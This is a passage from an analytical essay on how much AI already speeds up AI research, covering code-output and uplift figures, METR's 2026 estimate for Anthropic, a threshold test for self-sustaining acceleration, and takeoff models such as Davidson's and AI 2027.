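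A shortage of experiments would show up in a company's research budget. As AI labour gets cheaper, a company that can replace experiments with careful thought should spend a growing share of its budget on AI labour. If it can't, a growing share will go to experiment compute. In that case, agents would also wait longer for chips, and doubling their number would barely increase the improvements that make it into the next model. The company could also compare its small trial runs with its final training runs to see how often the ideas that did best in the trials still do best at full size.

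If human work were a bottleneck, staff would spend more and more of their time on a few kinds of task, perhaps choosing projects or checking results, and the company would keep hiring for those jobs while AI did nearly everything else. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each one. It publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks are proving hard to automate. If the apple-picking model is right, the company's records would also show agents making a burst of improvements after each new model, then fewer and fewer until the next.

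If training time were the bottleneck, finished improvements would pile up waiting for the next training run. In early 2025 Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, so a three-month run was a small part of the cycle. The closer that gap gets to the length of a run, the more training holds up progress. A company in that position has good reason to use its efficiency gains to shorten runs, which would remove some of the delay before full automation arrives.

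## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

If bottlenecks are strong, AI can do a large share of the work inside a company without making the company's models improve much faster. So it matters what a published figure measures. Some figures are counts of the code AI writes or the tasks it completes. Others are estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of the people who use it. Still others are estimates of how fast the models are improving.

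These measures gave very different numbers at Anthropic in 2026. Engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, staff guessed that AI made them 12 times faster at their own work, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Only METR's figure, by far the smallest, measures the speed of AI progress.

### Code written

In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

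The share of code that AI writes is less informative than the eightfold figure because it doesn't show whether total output has grown. If AI writes 80% of the code, engineers might be writing as much as before while AI adds four times that amount, or total output might be unchanged and engineers might be writing less. The eightfold figure measures output, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

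The METR researcher Kwa (2026) worked out what eight times the code would mean for research. (Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.) The calculation has three steps:

1. Assume that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps them with nothing else.
2. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, each researcher's output rises by $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8 times.
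3. Research also needs compute, which AI doesn't increase. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, the pace of research and development rises by $2.83^{0.55}$, or about 1.8 times.

The answer barely depends on the elasticity used in the second step. If the elasticity were 0.5, researchers would have shifted toward other work and would now spend only 17% of their time on code, so they would have to code 23 times faster to produce eight times as much. If it were 2, they would spend 83% of their time on code and would need to be only 4.8 times faster. Research output would rise 2.75-fold in the first case and 2.91-fold in the second.

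The same reasoning gives some evidence on human bottlenecks. Researchers produced more than twice as much code, which they would have had no reason to do if code were useless without a matching amount of other work. Kwa thinks the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, because a lower one would require implausibly fast coding.

The quality of the extra code matters more. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold figure by a rough central value of 1.8, which leaves 4.4 times as much useful code. If AI also helps less with the most important code, each researcher's output rises only about twofold. Some of the code also has little value, because people at METR have used AI to build things nobody would have bothered to code by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project.

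Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Using the same exponent, that makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since AI also helps with work other than code. Still, the calculation shows how an eightfold increase in code can correspond to less than a doubling of the pace of progress, even if all the reported numbers are accurate.

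### Tasks completed

The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. If AI took over 26% of the work at no cost, staff could spend all their time on the other 74%, giving each remaining task about 35% more time. If doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, research output would then rise by 35%, not 26-fold. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the work that people still supervise closely.

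OpenAI publishes similar evidence. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also claims that its agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

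OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) makes the intern seem less reliable. In October, agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. So although agents sometimes finish tasks lasting days, they still fail at more than half of these shorter ones. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give them. If researchers assign harder work as the agents improve, the doubling since March understates the progress.

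OpenAI also reported that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. This is only a rough guide to how much the company thinks the help is worth, because running the models costs OpenAI less than the list price. It also measures an input to research rather than the results, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use and research activity.

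Tests on set problems have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues note that in the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but solved few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Whole research projects are a harder test. Chan and colleagues describe an early proof of concept in which an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But Trehan and Chopra (2026), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found weaknesses in both research taste and execution in four attempts at autonomous research. These cases are too few to settle much, but agents seem to do best on problems such as optimisation,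 where they can easily check the result.

The strongest evidence that AI is also acquiring judgement comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Choosing the next step of a project is part of research taste, but it is easier than deciding which project to start. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own model.

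### What experiments and surveys of staff have found

A randomised trial is the obvious way to measure how much AI speeds up work. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

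That slowdown is out of date because the trial took place before coding agents were widely used. But the gap between what people believed and what happened is still a reason to distrust every self-reported figure since.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers in 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several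 agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

This problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out. METR has suggested shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed task.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed and value, because a researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour may have saved days on something of little use. The median respondent said AI tripled their speed, but the median multiplier for the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. Under one wording, respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

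Even the value figures could be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were overstating the value they had gained. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

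Anthropic's surveys have been weaker. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A March poll of about 130 participants put the productivity gain at roughly fourfold. By October, staff were voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and the average was 12-fold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the Slack result as very loose evidence.

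I give the exact values little weight, but the upward trend is harder to dismiss. For the trend to be false, people would have to be overestimating AI's help by a growing factor as they gained experience with it.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's work inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed some 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free for the analysis.

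METR started from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could first use them, so METR could track progress that outsiders couldn't see. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team combined this result with the interviews and other internal evidence to reach the overall estimate of about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, though this estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

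The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the index result, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison. Scores on many of its benchmarks are also close to the maximum.

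METR then had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That counts against Todd's suggestion in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in ability with Mythos might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute.

Other causes are harder to exclude. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. People invented these models, so capability can speed up sharply without AI doing the research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speedup. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now tried far more ideas with AI's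 help.

METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. Lifland and colleagues use METR's guess to calculate an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times. Their figure matches $2^{0.8}$, which treats the causes as factors that multiply. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

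Most of this speedup came from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet produce major advances in the core work of training models by itself, although some researchers saw early signs that this was starting to change.

### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are close to the numbers outsiders would need to estimate the returns to research. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since rivals could use a list of what sped up one company.

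METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It kept control of its conclusions but acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

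The difference between the public and private accounts had already mattered once. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but "about 2" would have told readers much more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

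### The 15% threshold test

Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of three quantities to be above 1: the returns to research, the increase in research effort that a more capable model provides, and the increase in capability that better algorithms provide.

They set the returns to research, $r$, at 1. From past models, they estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.72 (the mathematical constant $e$) adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch index, so each doubling adds about 4.5 points. Nobody has measured how much each extra point raises research effort, so they solve for the value that would just meet the condition:

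$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

When $r$ is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. Doubling efficiency makes models 4.5 points better, so those 4.5 points must double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers little or no help at the start of this period and, by the end, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. Since $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09, each point raised the uplift by about 9%. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to raise research effort about 12-fold.

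Even 9% is on the high side, because the staff probably overestimated their uplift and people are only one input to research. With Kwa's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold uplift multiplies total research effort by only 2.1, or about 5% per point.

### How the pace can double while the loop stays below the threshold

The threshold test is whether each improvement adds enough speed to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. A doubled pace shows only how fast the company is going now.

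Suppose that a company's efficiency used to double every six months, that AI has cut this to three, and that the number of staff and chips now stays fixed. If $r$ and $\lambda$ are both 1 and each index point is worth 9%, the next doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, but effort would have to double to keep up the pace. The doublings therefore take 3 months, then about 4, 5.5 and 7.5. By the fourth, the company is progressing more slowly than it was before AI. If each point were worth 15%, every doubling would take three months, and if it were worth more, each doubling would be shorter than the last.

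In practice, the company keeps hiring staff and buying chips, so its pace can stay doubled, or even rise, while the loop remains below the threshold.

### Whether newer figures change the result

METR's report estimates the pace directly instead of relying on what staff believe, so it allows a rough update. Anthropic gained those 16 points in at most 19 months, or at least ten points a year. If AI had no effect on the pace a year ago and now makes it 1.7 times as fast, research effort rose about 5% per point.

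| Evidence | Rise in research effort | Index points gained | Rise per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, taken at face value | 4 times | 16 | 9% |
| Staff survey, with labour's exponent at 0.55 | 2.1 times | 16 | 5% |
| METR's central estimate, over one year | 1.7 times | At least 10 | 5% or less |
| High end of METR's range, over one year | 2.4 times | At least 10 | 9% or less |
| Needed if $r$ is 1 | | | 15% |

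In the table, a pace 1.7 times as fast counts as 1.7 times the research effort, which is right only if $\lambda$ is 1. If parallel researchers duplicate so much work that $\lambda$ is 0.5, the same speedup would take almost three times the effort, and each point would be worth up to 11%, which is still too little.

These are averages, but the test depends on what the next point is worth, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Applying Kwa's steps to the first and last figures gives a 38% rise in research effort within about half a year. If the models gained at least five points in that time, each was worth up to 7%, compared with an average of 5% for the discounted survey figure. This estimate has all the problems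 of counting lines of code, but Lifland and colleagues also conclude that the uplift from each index point must have been rising recently.

The threshold falls as $r$ rises. It is about 11% per point at Chan and colleagues' average $r$ of 1.39, and about 7% at an $r$ of 2.1, which corresponds to efficiency growing tenfold a year. So the newer figures put Anthropic well short of self-sustaining acceleration if $r$ is about 1, but it may already be close if $r$ is about 2. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains had not reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

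### Naam's sceptical case

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion is not imminent, according to a summary by Smith, who published the essay. Naam is a futurist who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people did.

Much of the evidence supports Naam's view. At Anthropic, an eightfold increase in code has at most roughly doubled the pace of progress. Agents still fail at many short research tasks, and the threshold test comes out negative under its original assumptions. Someone can accept every uplift figure from the AI companies and still agree with Naam, because uplift alone doesn't make the loop self-sustaining.

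The best reply to Naam is that these numbers describe 2026 and are changing quickly. METR's report appeared more than five weeks after his essay. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues enough that they brought their forecasts forward. Naam's claim therefore looks right about the present strength of the loop but much less secure as a forecast for 2027, because doubling or tripling the gain per index point would be enough to reach even the 15% threshold.

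AI companies could measure that gain directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one index point more than Opus 4.7, so a company could give the newer model to randomly chosen research teams, leave the others with the older one, and compare their progress. If the teams with the newer model got 15% more research done, the loop would be at the threshold. Detecting a difference that small would take many teams, but the trial would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's trial, because nobody would have to work without AI.

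## Running a complete takeoff model

A takeoff model combines the returns to research, the bottlenecks and the present speedup in one simulation that produces a date or a duration. Tom Davidson built one in 2023 and a simpler one with a co-author in 2025, and the AI Futures Project has rebuilt its own several times. All these models depend heavily on a few inputs that nobody has measured, so how the modellers chose those inputs matters at least as much as the equations.

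### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 model starts with two guesses about effective compute. The first is how much it would take to train AI that can do all human mental work, a guess Davidson based on comparisons with the human brain. The second is how much less it would take to train AI that can do 20% of that work.

Between those two points, AI takes over research one task at a time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes a model that splits software and hardware research into many tasks, with AI automating more of them as effective compute grows. The amount of research done depends on the share of tasks automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI. The model then uses an equation like Jones's to calculate how much that research improves software. Better software raises effective compute, which allows AI to automate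 more tasks.

Suppose automating 100% of tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Without feedback, crossing that gap takes four years. If partial automation makes growth 1.5 times as fast in the second year and twice as fast from the third, crossing it takes two years and nine months. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

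With Davidson's settings, the model predicts that AI able to do everything people can will arrive in 2040. In a retrospective quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander finds that Davidson was close on spending and the price of computing. But Davidson assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 4-fold gain and a 240-fold one. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

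### Three inputs for a software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their simulation later, when AI has just automated all of AI research. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. They hold the supply of chips fixed, and the result depends on three inputs.

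The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as that labour arrives. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When the survey asked about each source of speed-up separately, the average was 14, nearly three times as high. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so they double these averages to get speed-ups of 10 and 28 for software alone. Another estimate, based on how much researchers said a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down, was 21. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is more cautious than most of this evidence suggests.

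They based their initial estimate of the returns to research, $r$, on data on research effort and efficiency. They lowered it because experiment compute stays fixed, and adjusted it again because AI researchers get smarter as well as more numerous. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

The third input, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, has the least evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes $10^{28}$ operations. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Better data and better learning methods might take AI well beyond human efficiency, but how far is mostly guesswork. They put the total gain at a factor of $10^6$ to $10^{16}$. Only the first $10^4$ has the human brain as a reference point, which leaves a trillion-fold gain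 without one at the top of the range.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this range as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are far more sceptical, and doubt that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

### One run by hand

The model measures software by how much research labour it provides. Davidson and Houlden assume that this had been doubling every three months before full automation. That is faster than training efficiency alone, because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run. Each doubling takes

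$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

times as long as the one before, where $p$ allows for the diminishing returns to adding labour. With $p$ at 0.3, the other inputs near their middle values and the limit ten years of progress away, a run goes like this:

1. An eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling from three months to about 11 days.
2. At an $r$ of 1.2, the formula gives 0.97, so the second doubling takes about 3% less time.
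3. Software provided half of past progress, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. A limit ten years away is therefore 80 doublings away.
4. The model lowers $r$ by the same amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. Here it falls by 0.015 each time. After 14 doublings it is just below 1 and a doubling takes 9 days, the fastest it ever gets.
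5. Doublings then take longer and longer. By the end of the year there have been about 34, which is a little over four years of overall progress.

Changing one input at a time and keeping the others the same gives these results:

| Input changed | Years of progress in one year, low value | Middle value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8 or 32 times) | 1.1 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Returns to research (0.4, 1.2 or 3.6) | 1.0 | 4.2 | 10, the limit |
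| Distance to the limit (6, 10 or 16 years) | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

If either of the first two inputs is at the low end of its range, fully automating AI research leaves overall progress at about its present pace, because the gains from software only make up for the end of gains from new chips. Doubling $p$ to 0.6 barely changes the result.

The distance to the limit has little effect on a typical run, but it determines whether the most extreme runs are possible. For example, if the limit is six years of progress away, no speed-up can produce ten years of progress.

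Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn from across the ranges. They found about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The chance of three years of progress in four months was about 40%. They say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", but they stand by the rougher conclusion that progress over a year could easily be 3 times as fast as today and might be 10 times as fast, but that 30 times would take a radically new kind of AI.

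Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers. The AI Futures Project objects to this unit because it thinks an explosion would come mainly from better research taste. The objection is fair, but data on AI's research taste are even scarcer than data on efficiency.

### How AI 2027 fitted a century of research into a year

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as 80th-percentile fast.

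Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speed of takeoff in AI 2027 by asking how long each step would take human researchers working without AI on a fixed stock of chips. They then divided each time by how much AI would speed up the work. The table uses their median figures, with the speed-up rising by a constant percentage for each year of human work completed.

| Step | Human-only time (80% range) | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
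|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| To general superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

In this simplified version, 118 years of human research takes about ten months, close to their published median of a year. If the last step needed a million years of human work, it would take about 1,700 years even with AI's help. Their 80% range for when superintelligence arrives was accordingly wide, from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

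Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at four years for the first step by imagining what the superhuman coder might still lack. They guessed two years of human work if it needed only new training tasks, and about five if training the missing skills took much more compute or a scientific advance. This reasoning is sensible, but another informed person could easily have halved or doubled the numbers.

### The December 2025 rebuild

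The AI Futures Model, which replaced this method, simulates the whole path in three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and the period after AI has replaced human researchers. It includes growth in compute, which the earlier takeoff forecast left out.

With Lifland's median settings, the rebuilt model moved the arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Three changes added about a year each: new parameter estimates, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute, which the old model had ignored. The other two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had unintentionally assumed that if AI doubled research productivity, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, as though ideas never got harder to find. It also had a bug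 in how it estimated AI's help in the years before full automation.

Takeoff also became slower. If only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the last in the median run. The doublings would get shorter in 38% of runs.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for an intelligence explosion) | 2030 | |
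| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | 2032 | Rebuilt model, with less help from early automation |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons were growing faster |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New data, and anchors in uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The forecasts moved further than the last row shows, because the milestones differ. In August, Lifland expected the automated coder in 2030, but by November expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

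According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the April revision came mostly from METR's data on time horizons. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. Unlike the new doubling times, which follow from measurements, this change reflects his revised judgment about a threshold that nobody can measure.

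### Anchoring the model in uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the team added two alternatives to the time horizon for estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on uplift and the other on revenue. For the uplift method, Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 at the time, assumed that the help (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and took an uplift of 20 to correspond to an automated coder. The help therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

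The revenue method starts from the leading company's yearly revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, and extrapolates to the revenue a company might have when it builds an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute goes to customers. The revenue a company would have at that point is another guess.

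All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The update also made the model simulate training runs explicitly, whereas before, software improvements could take effect without a training run. This change slowed the modeled takeoff somewhat.

### The November 2026 revision

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report on Anthropic that AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the model's August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of at least that large a speedup by November 2026 below 4%. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, a simulation that roughly reproduces *AI 2027* reaches 1.7 only around April 2027, so reality would be about five months ahead of the scenario.

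The team responded by discarding every simulated run that didn't show a speedup of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the runs that remained, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because those runs had less growth behind them. Simpler methods gave later dates:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027.
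- Extending the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch index gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the uplift that employees report gives mid-2028.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

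Filtering the runs is reasonable if the model is basically right and only its settings were off. But a result this unlikely under the model could also mean that the model is missing something, in which case the surviving runs match the speedup for the wrong reasons. The paper describes a search for the error but reaches no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations are less exposed to this problem, and most still point to 2027, though several rely on the same evidence from Anthropic.

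In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks the missing factor may be experiment compute. METR's report didn't rule out that faster growth in experiment compute caused the acceleration. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic's experiment compute were twice what the trend predicts, one model that Tadepalli cites implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

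Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps staff as much as the speedup requires. In the same model, researchers would have to be about seven times as fast for AI to account for an overall speedup of 1.6. A company in that position would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its staff, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to avoid going back from the latest AI to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers are only about 1.3 times as fast, far below the required seven, though 1.3 understates AI's total effect because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

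Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards full automation arriving soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after it. A doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that scarce compute makes extra labour useless, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson expects progress to become two to three times faster even without any acceleration after full automation. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

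### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough for its authors to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with what had happened by the end of 2025 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%, and the August forecast gave a range of 70% to 90%.

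At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. A further adjustment for slower growth in compute and staff moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the scenario's 85%. AI's speedup of research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the authors now think their starting estimate was too high.

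Second Thoughts objects that uplift was only 17% of what the authors had predicted, by their own estimate, and that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centres. This is a serious problem because a takeoff depends far more on uplift than on either. One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Revenue is relevant because customers pay for useful work, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up research.

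The November revision makes the grading harder to interpret. The February grading put uplift far behind the scenario, while the November revision put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of it. The two measures aren't identical, and AI did improve quickly in 2026, but such a large reversal suggests that at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

### Precise dates from guessed inputs

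Critics often complain that takeoff models produce dates, such as February 2027, that look like measurements but depend largely on guesses. In one example, an outside critic worked through the *AI 2027* timelines model and noticed that a graph the team had shared didn't represent the model's typical output. The team agreed, dropped one of its arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, and paid the critic $500. When the team later graded its forecasts, progress in METR's measured horizon matched the pace of a typical model run but was only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph.

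Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the time horizon itself. Using figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies, Naam calculates that the horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long as the tasks that AI completes there 80% of the time. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which matters because a forecast could more easily allow for a constant one. This is a strong objection to any forecast that treats the benchmark horizon as the length of job AI can do, but a weaker one to the uplift method, which tries to measure the effect on real work directly.

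Takeoff models have to rely more on guesswork once AI passes human ability. The AI Futures Model assumes that a top researcher's choice of experiments is worth about four times a median researcher's, and that this value keeps multiplying at the same rate as AI moves past the top of the human range. An AI three times as far above the median as the best human would then choose experiments worth $4^3$, or 64, times the median researcher's. No one has observed a researcher like that, so the extrapolation could be far too high or far too low.

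Kokotajlo and Lifland say they use intuition because there isn't enough evidence to forecast takeoff speeds without it, and the AI Futures Project argues that a model at least lets others see and change the guesses. Critics could find the errors in *AI 2027* because the authors had published their code and assumptions. Someone who simply says that takeoff will be slow is also guessing, but gives critics less to check. It makes sense to use these models to compare assumptions and to give their exact dates little weight.

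### Checks to run on any takeoff model

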